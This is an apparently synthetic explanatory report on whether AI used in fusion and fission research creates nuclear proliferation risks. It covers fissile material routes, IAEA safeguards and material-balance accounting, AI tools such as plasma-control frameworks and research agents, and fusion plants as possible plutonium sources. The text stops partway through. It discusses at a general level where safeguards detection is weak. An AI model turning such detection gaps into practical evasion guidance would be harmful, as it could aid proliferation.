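# Does AI in fusion and fission research create nuclear proliferation risks that safeguards should address?

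## What does a nuclear weapon require, and what do safeguards check?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the material and knowledge to make them, to states or groups without them. The main international check on it is safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Scientists now use artificial intelligence to run fusion experiments and design reactors, and anyone can ask a general-purpose AI model expert questions about nuclear science. Much of that science is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons applications, so faster civilian research might also help someone build a bomb sooner. The risk depends on which parts of making a bomb are hard, and which of them inspectors can see.

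### Fission, fusion and fissile material

In fission, a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, such as that of uranium-235, and splits it into two lighter ones. The split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady, so that on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a bomb, each fission causes more than one other on average, so the reaction grows rapidly and ends in about a millionth of a second. Few materials can sustain a chain reaction that fast. Specialists call them fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

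Fusion is the reverse of fission, in that two light nuclei join into a heavier one. Lashanlo (2026) explains in *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations*, a primer for the US weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that the product weighs slightly less than the original nuclei and the missing mass appears as energy. Most researchers work with deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Because nuclei repel each other, the fuel must be heated before they will fuse, to above 100 million degrees Celsius in a magnetic device. Magnetic fusion holds a very low-density plasma in magnetic fields for seconds or longer. Inertial fusion compresses a small fuel capsule to very high density for some billionths of a second. Livermore's National Ignition Facility does this with 192 lasers, and in December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05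 megajoules of laser light.

Thermonuclear weapons also use fusion, but in today's designs a fission explosion ignites the fusion fuel, as the nonproliferation scholars Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The fission stage needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a country with neither does not have a bomb, however good its fusion laboratory is.

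There are two routes to the fissile material for a weapon. One is enrichment, which starts from natural uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through a long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched.

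The other route is reprocessing. In a uranium-fuelled reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel. That fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control from behind thick shielding. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium.

The problem arises because both routes have ordinary civilian uses. In its 1968 safeguards rules, the IAEA described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapons material (the rules appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

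### Why material has been the bottleneck

The basic principle of a fission bomb has been public since the 1940s. What would-be nuclear states have struggled to get is the material.

Libya is the plainest case of a country that had a weapon design but lacked the material for a bomb. Kelley (2023), who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, describes the case in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Libya had bought help with enrichment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Western intelligence services had a good view of those dealings but were surprised to learn that Libya had also received drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device. Libya's effort to produce the material was failing, and it gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without building a bomb. Because it never had the material, nobody found out whether its engineers could have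 turned the drawings into a working weapon.

In Iraq in 1991, weapon design was also further along than production of the nuclear material. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a member of the inspecting team, describes a large, well-funded weapons project that had done theoretical calculations and begun some engineering. Iraq had secretly produced six grams of plutonium, while the IAEA's planning figure for a first bomb is eight kilograms. Iraq was also pursuing enriched uranium by several methods, but that work was behind the weapon design too.

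Weaponization, turning fissile material into a working, deliverable weapon, is still difficult. It takes skills in explosives, electronics and metalworking, and much tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Allison and Herzog think AI may lower this barrier. But obtaining fissile material has historically been harder than weaponization, which matters when judging how much such help would be worth. Someone with a better weapon design but no material would be in roughly the same position as Libya, which had a weapon design but no fissile material to use in it.

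Material production is also much easier to detect than weaponization. Allison and Herzog explain that enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large installations, while weaponization can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Governments and inspectors have therefore concentrated on fissile material, since producing it is the main constraint on a weapons programme and can reveal that one exists.

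Iraq had examples of both. Tarmiya was an enrichment plant that used giant electromagnets, though the government described it as a transformer factory. Thorne reports that the first inspection team noticed a huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which made sense for making transformers. When Iraq tried to move the equipment out of the inspectors' reach, it needed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. The weapons design work was housed in two buildings in central Baghdad. Inspectors went there because of an intelligence tip, and they learned what the buildings were for because a security lapse had left the documents inside.

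Even a visible facility can go undetected, however. Inspectors reached Tarmiya only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Before that, the IAEA had only press speculation.

### From the treaty to the inspector

The legal starting point is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

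The first four articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), set out its core bargain. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. The other states promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. A state may lawfully enrich uranium under inspection, and Kelley notes that a country in good standing could in theory hold weapon-grade uranium. A state may also leave the treaty on three months' notice. Safeguards therefore give other governments warning and time to respond, but do not keep states away from sensitive technology.

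Safeguards begin when a non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares what nuclear material it has, where it is and how it moves. The state also gives the agency design information, which covers the layout of each plant, the flow of material through it, and the points where that flow can be measured. It must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a new facility. Inspectors then check that the facility matches its declared design.

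Inspectors then account for the material. They count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and take small samples for laboratory analysis, as the IAEA describes in its outline of inspections. They compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody at the container, inspectors need not measure its contents again. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

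How closely the IAEA inspects depends partly on the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the physical minimum for a bomb.

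The formal aim of safeguards is "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity, and deterrence through the risk of early detection, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. What counts as timely depends on how much work the material still needs before it can be used in a weapon.

| Material | IAEA estimate of time to finished metal parts | IAEA timeliness goal |
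|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure or mixed compounds of the same, outside used fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 12 months |

The conversion times come from the IAEA glossary and the goals from IAEA training material, and the two match only loosely. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that had everything else ready could in principle finish the metal parts before the next scheduled check. But the conversion times are estimates based on strong assumptions, namely that the workshops exist, the processes have been tried out, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are already built and tested. They also leave out transport and final assembly.

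Iran shows what happens to safeguards when inspectors lose access. In July 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Almost a year later, its inspectors still could not inspect the sites affected by the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attacks. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On 26 June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced that an interim accord between the United States and Iran would let inspectors back in. Kelly (2026) reports in *Iran deal grants access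 to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that they would first check whether the old seals were intact and whether anything was missing.

### A material balance, with errors

Nuclear accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. The operator takes what was there at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the answer with what is on the shelves at the end. The gap is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

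MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power reactor because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. Material unaccounted for (MUF) there should be exactly zero, and any other figure means that something has gone wrong. Accounting is harder at plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, because nobody can measure a tank of solution perfectly and some material always clings to the pipes.

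Take an imaginary reprocessing plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, separates another 800, ships 790, and finds 102 at the end. Then

MUF = 100 + 800 − 790 − 102 = 8 kilograms

The plant's records show one significant quantity of plutonium missing. Under standards that the IAEA drew up in the 1970s and still lists, the expected uncertainty in closing the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1%, which is 8 kilograms out of 800. The apparent loss is therefore exactly one standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant where nothing was taken would show a loss at least that big about one year in six, so inspectors cannot accuse anybody on that basis.

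An alarm threshold that limits false alarms to one year in twenty would be about 13 kilograms, and a real loss of 8 kilograms would trigger it only about a quarter of the time. A plant ten times as large, with the same percentage error, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Enrichment plants have a lower expected uncertainty of 0.2%.

Accounting alone is not enough at large bulk plants, so the IAEA also checks the operator's instruments, monitors the flow of material while the plant is running, and uses cameras and seals to make sure that nothing leaves by an undeclared path. More precise measurement at declared plants would help a good deal, but it would provide no information about plants that a state has not declared.

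### What Iraq changed

Iraq joined the NPT at the outset, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. According to Thorne, the facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. A former inspector interviewed for a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) training series recalls that the visits fell in April and November, and that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else between visits. After the 1991 war, Iraq admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported and to working on three methods of enrichment.

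The former inspector doesn't think this was a failure of the agency, and that is mostly fair. After the war, the highly enriched reactor fuel that Iraq had declared was still there, buried in pits on farmland, and Iraqi staff readily showed the inspectors where. The system had tracked what it was set up to track. Its flaw was that it checked whether declarations were correct but did little to check whether they were complete.

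The main remedy was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplement that a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol in force tells the IAEA about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, its fuel-cycle research, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to an IAEA leaflet, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases 2, and may take environmental samples elsewhere. The samples are useful because enrichment and reprocessing leave traces that are hard to remove completely.

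With these powers the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a country is still in peaceful use, not just the material the country has declared. It calls this the broader conclusion. In June 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service put the number of states with that conclusion at 75, with evaluation still under way for another 63 (EEAS, 2026). The rest of the world gets weaker assurance. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA vouches only for the particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, and only for selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states.

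The protocol is voluntary, and without it the IAEA's access is limited. The agency can demand a "special inspection" at other places, but Kelley says it has never used that right, apart from two minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and he considers the right forfeited. That is harsh, since the right still stands in the agreements, but few governments would expect the agency to use it lightly.

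Kelley's account also shows a limit that no protocol has removed. The IAEA's staff are experts in nuclear material, but weapons are largely outside their expertise. South Africa had built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them before it invited inspectors in. The agency's accountants could trace the material, though this was complicated, but the agency could not verify on its own what had happened to the weapons. In Libya, member states had to send two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-weapon states, to read the bomb drawings. Safeguards also don't cover tritium, which is a fusion fuel and an ingredient of many modern weapons.

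### Export controls and secrecy

National governments run two other barriers, export controls and secrecy law. Export controls require a company or laboratory to get permission before it sends sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. Their basis in the NPT is the second paragraph of Article III, in which states promise not to supply nuclear material, or equipment made especially for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Secrecy law covers information about weapon design. In the United States, for example, the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government declassifies it. Both barriers have failed at times. Iraq ran what Thorne calls a "highly successful procurement network", and the drawings in Libya had once been a government secret.

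Each barrier protects something different, so a given use of AI may get past one but not the others. Three questions help in assessing any such use. First, does it make fissile material easier to produce or divert? Safeguards and export controls are strongest at this step, which is also where programmes have most often stalled. Second, does it supply knowledge of weapons physics or engineering, which secrecy protects and IAEA inspectors are poorly placed to notice? Third, does it help a state or group conceal its activities, either by reducing the kind of traces that revealed Tarmiya or by making a false declaration harder to detect?

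## How is AI used in fusion and fission research, and how much does it speed things up?

Nuclear researchers use three kinds of AI tool. The most common is the specialised scientific model, trained on nuclear or plasma data for a single job, such as imitating a slow simulation, controlling a plasma or searching for a better design. Another is the research agent, a general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that can plan a study, write and run code, read papers and revise the plan when results are poor. The third is a general-purpose model that companies use to draft engineering and licensing documents. The kind of tool matters a good deal for proliferation, because an agent works on whatever its user asks about, while a model trained on one machine's data is of little use beyond that machine.

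All of these tools save time, but usually less than the headline figures suggest, because calculation is only part of a nuclear project.

### Surrogate models

Much nuclear research consists of simulation. Calculating how fast turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, for example, requires solving a set of equations numerically, which can take hours on a large computer. A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that reproduces the simulation's answers in a fraction of the time.

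To build a neural network that can replace a slow simulation, researchers choose a range for each input, such as temperature, density and magnetic field. They run the simulation at perhaps a few thousand points across those ranges. Then they train the network on most of the runs, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the simulation's. They test it on the remaining runs and, if the error is small enough, use it instead of the simulation.

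AI surrogates can produce results in milliseconds that take simulations hours, according to *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (Agnello, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a review by fusion and AI specialists. One type of neural network has predicted how a plasma evolves about a million times faster than a conventional solver. The Sandia weapons laboratory helped develop a similar tool for materials, which calculates the electronic structure of a 2,000-atom sample more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

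These figures leave out the computing time needed for training. If a simulation takes three hours and the surrogate needs 2,000 runs to learn from, researchers spend 6,000 hours of computing before they get their first fast answer. Simulating 50 cases directly would take only 150 hours. Agnello and colleagues also note that by the time a training set exists, conventional methods have often already found the answer. Surrogates are therefore most useful when someone needs the same calculation thousands of times, as in real-time control or a search through many possible designs. Researchers can also reduce the computing needed for training by using the model to select the most informative simulation to run next. This has made training more than four times as efficient for some surrogates of plasma turbulence and exhaust.

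More seriously, a surrogate is reliable only within the range of its training data. For example, a plasma may lose little heat until its temperature gradient passes some threshold, after which turbulence sets in and the losses rise sharply. A network trained only on runs below the threshold will have learned that heat loss barely changes with the gradient. Given a steeper gradient, it will probably extend that trend and predict low losses, and its output may give no sign that the prediction is wrong. Agnello and colleagues warn that many models make such predictions with "a false degree of confidence".

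Researchers can partly remedy these problems by building physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, into the training, or by combining a network with a conventional simulation. A group at MIT took the second approach to predict how a plasma behaves while operators shut it down, using only a few hundred past experiments. Some models also estimate their own uncertainty, but these estimates don't cover physics that the original simulation left out.

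This weakness limits how useful a stolen or shared surrogate could be to a weapons programme. A network trained on the thin plasma of a tokamak, the ring-shaped machine that most magnetic fusion researchers use, cannot predict how the dense, exploding matter inside a bomb behaves. The limit is less clear for inertial fusion, which weapons laboratories also study.

### Controlling a plasma

Plasma control is where AI has most clearly changed what an experiment can do. Disturbances in a tokamak can grow within milliseconds, but a focused human operator needs a second or more to react. Full simulations are also too slow to use during an experiment, since some take days or months.

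Learned controllers for fusion plasma are recent. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and Swiss researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to shape the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne. Princeton Engineering (2024) described a controller that learned from past experiments how to keep the magnetic field lines from tearing, which can end the fusion reaction. Teams built most such controllers from scratch as one-off demonstrations.

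PACMAN, a software framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL), lets many AI models run on one system. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes how it works on DIII-D, a US government tokamak in San Diego. PPPL announced the results in September 2026. The software first collects the tokamak's measurements and checks them for errors. Machine-learning models then estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do, and controllers turn those estimates into commands. A last stage checks for conflicting commands, applies fixed limits and sends the commands to the hardware. Each loop typically takes about 20 milliseconds.

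The team reported five experiments:

| Task | What PACMAN adjusted | Model's running time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the plasma's pressure at a target and form internal barriers against heat loss | Particle-beam and microwave heating | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Avoid tearing | Aim of the microwave beams | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Particle-beam power | 0.65 milliseconds |
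| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 milliseconds |

In the tearing experiment, the model estimates the probability that a tear will form within a set time, and rules determine the response. When the probability passes 10%, the first microwave source turns towards the layer where the tear would start. A second follows at 20%, and so on. The model predicts a tear about 200 milliseconds ahead, while a conventional controller can respond only once the tear has begun.

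Only four of the five experiments involved control. In the fifth, on edge bursts, PACMAN passed its prediction to a separate program that decided what to do. PACMAN is also too slow for some events, such as a sudden vertical jump of the plasma, which can develop in less than a millisecond. If a measurement is missing or two controllers disagree, PACMAN sends no command. The team chose this for safety, though they admit that doing nothing can sometimes be worse than a bad action.

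PACMAN also saved the researchers time. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that building the framework and installing the first model took months, while adding the second took a couple of days. This speeds up research, but only at the step of getting a new controller onto the machine, and time on the tokamak is still scarce.

None of this helps anyone obtain fissile material. The models are small (one common format limits each to about 3 megabytes), and they contain patterns in the behavior of plasma in the DIII-D tokamak.

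### Foundation models for fusion

The researchers expect PACMAN to be easy to adapt to other tokamaks, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). The software may well transfer, but the models inside it may not, because models built on data from a single machine often predict badly on others. One solution is a foundation model, which researchers train on data from many sources and then adapt to particular tasks with a little extra training.

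Fusion researchers have made little progress in training models on large, broad datasets. Agnello and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody was actively pursuing this and that most machine learning in the field still used older, narrower methods. In early projects, researchers have trained models on unlabelled measurements and then tuned them to recognise instabilities. The main obstacle is that most fusion data is not public. Secrecy and export controls are part of the reason, but the larger reason is that few laboratories have had the money to put their records into usable form.

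On 14 September 2026, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) signed a declaration of intent to "explore" linking their fusion computers, SUNRISE in Britain and STELLAR-AI in the United States, according to UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026). They would train the same models on data from two compact tokamaks of similar design, MAST Upgrade in Oxfordshire and NSTX-U in New Jersey. The long-term goal is a shared foundation model for this type of tokamak, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026), which gives the cost as £45 million for SUNRISE and $13 million for STELLAR-AI. So far this is a plan between two close allies and has produced no results.

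### Research agents

Specialised models each answer one kind of question, but research agents can also do some of the work of deciding what to ask. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, has built a set of cooperating agents called URSA. A researcher gives it a broad scientific goal. One agent breaks the goal into steps, and others search the literature, write code and run computational experiments. The system then proposes and refines a hypothesis. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that researchers have used URSA for materials discovery and for designing inertial fusion capsules, but it gives no figure for the time saved.

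The department does give an estimate for a neighbouring field. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an agent plans chemical experiments to recover valuable metals such as magnesium and samarium from waste and scrap, then uses the results to plan the next round. The department expects this to cut the search for a good separation method from months or years to days. Here AI shortens laboratory work as well as calculation, but only because the laboratory has also automated the experiments.

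General-purpose models also have limits in this role. They take seconds to respond, which is too slow to control a plasma directly. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, concluded from the government's descriptions of its AI research goals that off-the-shelf language models alone would not be enough and that many of the goals would need purpose-built models. Agents often work by using specialised tools, including simulation codes that experts have tested against experiments. An agent's capabilities therefore depend partly on which codes and data its user can get, and governments already restrict the most sensitive of these through export controls and secrecy.

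### Drafting licence applications

Before building a reactor, a developer has to convince a regulator that the design is safe. The application is very long, and it has to address every relevant rule and stay consistent with the engineering drawings and safety calculations. Language models suit much of this work. A developer can give a model the design files and the regulations, have it draft sections in the required format, and then have it list any rules the draft doesn't address.

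Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced a toolkit of this kind in 2026. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as using generative AI for drafting and "gap analysis", alongside tools for engineering design. There is disagreement about whether regulators should rely on documents written this way. The time saved is easy to overestimate, because the regulator still has to review the application and the developer has to run the tests whose results go into it.

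### From faster calculation to faster projects

The most ambitious published targets come from the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to apply AI across science, energy and national security. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy published *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which lists 26 goals. For nuclear power, the department wants to use AI, supervised by people, to design, license, manufacture, construct and operate reactors, with "at least 2x schedule acceleration" and operating costs cut by more than 50%. For fusion, it wants a digital platform that would simulate whole facilities. The programme also funds military and nonproliferation work, with goals for maintaining the US nuclear deterrent and keeping nuclear materials away from proliferators.

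The main nuclear power project is Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. In July 2026 it won the largest of 278 Genesis awards, $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Its AI agents are meant to coordinate engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction. The U.S. Department of Energy says the project aims to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster, which would lay the groundwork for halving the time to deploy a reactor.

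These are goals, and some simple arithmetic shows how demanding they are. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that AI affects, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes that share. If the stages follow one another, the whole project speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If computing takes up two years of a ten-year project, using AI to make it ten times faster shortens the project to 8.2 years. Even a surrogate model that runs a million times faster than a simulation can't shorten the project to less than eight years, a speedup of 1.25 times, because the other work still takes that long. To halve the schedule, AI would have to save five years, at least three of them from work other than computing.

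The same method works for the Prometheus targets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reactor takes three years to design and license, two years to manufacture, and five years to construct and start up:

| Stage | Before | If AI meets the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Design and licensing | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Manufacturing | 2 years | 0.7 years |
| Construction and start-up | 5 years | 5 years |
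| Total | 10 years | 6 years |

Meeting both targets in full would make this project about 1.7 times faster, which is a large gain but short of double. If construction took four years and design and licensing took four, the total would fall to about five years and the project would just about meet the goal. If construction takes more than half of the schedule, no improvement elsewhere can halve the total time. The stages also overlap in practice, so making parts faster may save no time if the factory makes them while builders are pouring concrete.

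The same limit applies to a weapons programme. If a state spends most of its time trying to produce fissile material, as Libya and Iraq did, faster weapon design brings the first bomb only slightly closer. But the formula applies only if the team could eventually have done the work without AI. No human operator could do what PACMAN does, however long the experiment lasted, and a weapons programme that lacks a crucial specialist may be unable to proceed at all. Help that allows such a programme to continue could matter much more than the share of time it saves would suggest.

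### What AI does not speed up

In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Modern Physics (2026) presented "AI for ADANES", a plan to build AI into every stage of the life of ADANES, a type of reactor the academy has proposed. (Some press accounts, including Zaremba's, mistake ADANES itself for an AI system.) In the reactor, a particle accelerator fires protons at a metal target, which releases neutrons into a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so the reaction stops when the accelerator does. ADANES is meant to generate power, breed new fuel and break down long-lived waste. 第一财经's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists four planned uses of AI: fast simulation to shorten design, control of the system, early warning of faults, and quicker safety assessment.

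The test facility for ADANES is still under construction. 叶 and 刁 (2026), in *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, trace ADANES to proposals from 2008. Construction began in 2021 and the builders expect to finish in 2028, with an industrial demonstration plant to follow. The facility includes a 300-metre tunnel for a superconducting accelerator whose components work at −271 °C. A speck of dust can ruin a component, so workers have to assemble the critical parts in extremely clean rooms. The AI plan came five years after construction began, so this project is not a fair test of what AI could do if used from the start. But much of the remaining work is assembly and testing, which software cannot do by itself.

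Materials are a similar constraint in fusion. A power plant running on deuterium and tritium would bombard its inner walls with neutrons of 14 million electronvolts. Most existing data on radiation damage comes from fission reactors, where the neutrons typically have less than 2 million electronvolts. Agnello and colleagues explain that damage from fusion neutrons may differ in kind as well as amount. Few facilities can produce a realistic neutron flux. One under construction in Granada, Spain, will be expensive to run and able to test only a limited number of samples for years.

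AI helps before and between the tests. Microsoft researchers used it to find promising alloys in weeks rather than years, and researchers can use other models to choose which sample to test next to learn the most. Agnello and colleagues think that AI, large computers and automated laboratories together could cut the time it takes to qualify a new material to just a few years. That seems optimistic while test facilities are so scarce, because researchers still have to expose each candidate to a neutron source and wait for the damage to accumulate.

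A finished reactor also needs fuel. Even if AI halves the design time, a developer may then have to wait for a supplier to mine and enrich uranium and make it into fuel. A fusion plant needs tritium, which is so scarce that designers plan to breed it inside the plant. AI may help engineers design and run the equipment that makes these materials, but output still depends on how much equipment exists and how long it operates.

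## Could fusion power plants supply material for weapons?

A fusion power plant running on deuterium and tritium would need no uranium or plutonium, but it would produce an intense stream of neutrons that could turn uranium into plutonium if someone placed uranium in their path. It would also hold large amounts of tritium and enriched lithium, both of which have uses in thermonuclear weapons. Nobody has built such a plant yet, so the evidence on its risks comes from calculations and from experience with smaller machines.

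### What the plant contains

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries away 14.1 of the 17.6 million electronvolts released. It flies out of the plasma into the blanket, a thick surrounding layer of material that contains lithium. The blanket turns the neutron's energy into heat for generating electricity. The neutron can also strike a lithium nucleus and produce tritium, which the plant burns as fuel. To keep running, a plant must make more tritium than it burns, to cover losses.

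Uranium-238 in the blanket would turn into plutonium, as it does in a fission reactor. Thorium would turn into uranium-233, which can also be used in a bomb. Uranium-238 and thorium are called fertile materials. An ordinary fusion plant doesn't need them in its blanket, so someone would have to add them on purpose.

Even a plant whose operator follows the rules might contain a little uranium. Some designs use a molten salt made with beryllium, which often contains uranium as an impurity. Ball, Peterson and colleagues calculated in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024) that with 100 parts of uranium per million in the beryllium, a plant would build up about a kilogram of plutonium in five years at full power. Purer beryllium would largely solve this, but until suppliers provide it, inspectors could not treat every trace of uranium as proof of cheating.

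### A secret plant, hidden production and open breakout

Much of the later work builds on Glaser and Goldston (2012), *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy*. Glaser worked at Princeton University, and Goldston worked both there and at its plasma physics laboratory. The US Department of Energy owns the laboratory and partly funded the study. The paper covers a secret plant, hidden production of weapons material in a declared plant, and breakout, in which a state expels the inspectors and makes the material as fast as it can. It does not cover the links between inertial fusion and weapon design.

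| Case | Fusion power assumed | Plutonium produced | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret plant | 1.8 megawatts | 3.5 kg a year | Power supply, cooling, buildings, traces of tritium |
| Hidden production | 2,660 megawatts | 8 kg a year | Radiation from fertile material in the coolant |
| Breakout | 2,660 megawatts | First 8 kg within 1–2 months | The state's own expulsion of inspectors |

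A full-size fusion power station is far too big to hide, so Glaser and Goldston looked at the smallest device that might make plutonium in secret. They used a published concept that already relied on optimistic assumptions about physics and engineering. The device would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid continuously and take more than two years to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's significant quantity. It would also need a heavy power line, a large cooling system, thick shielding and equipment for handling radioactive parts remotely. Based on experience with an earlier Princeton tokamak, they expected the device's tritium leaks to be detectable tens of kilometres away. They concluded that no state could credibly build and run such a plant in secret.

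In a declared plant, a state would have to hide only the fertile material and the equipment for handling it. Glaser and Goldston assumed a blanket of liquid lead and lithium, and an operator trying to make 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233 a year. Uranium and the by-products of irradiated thorium give off gamma rays of known energies. Glaser and Goldston calculated that a detector next to a one-litre sample of the coolant would identify uranium in minutes and thorium in seconds. They did not work out how much other radiation in the plant would interfere, so real measurements might take longer.

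In a breakout, a state makes weapons material openly, and the risk depends on how long other governments have to respond. Glaser and Goldston estimated that a fusion plant would take one to two months to produce its first 8 kilograms of plutonium, with most of that time spent modifying and restarting the plant. After that it could make about 20 kilograms a week. A state that breaks out with fission plants may already have plutonium in its used fuel or in storage, while a fusion plant that had run as declared would have essentially none. Other governments could also stop a fusion plant by disabling its power supply, cooling towers or magnet refrigeration. These stand well away from the reactor, so damaging them would not spread radioactive material.

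Glaser and Goldston concluded that fusion could be much less risky than fission, provided designers make room for safeguards. In a companion study, *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*, they put this more strongly, calling safeguards a requirement if fusion is to be "highly attractive" on nonproliferation grounds.

### The argument that fusion needs no safeguards

Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, used many of the same numbers but concluded that safeguards are unnecessary. Two of the six authors worked for Helion Energy, an American company developing fusion power, and a third for the law firm Hogan Lovells. The team did not consider a secret plant or hidden production credible. They accepted that breakout is possible, but thought governments could deal with it more easily at a fusion plant than at a fission plant. Commercial fusion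 plants would not be designed to take in uranium and produce plutonium, so a state would have to alter one substantially. They therefore favoured export controls, which already cover other goods that are harmless unless misused.

They also suggested building controls into fusion plants. A supplier could keep the ability to switch a plant off remotely, or use components that would fail under neutron bombardment before the plant could make 8 kilograms of plutonium. Sensors could shut the plant down if they detected fissile material.

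Both pairs of conclusions rest on similar physics, but they differ on whether the risk is low by itself or only with independent checks.

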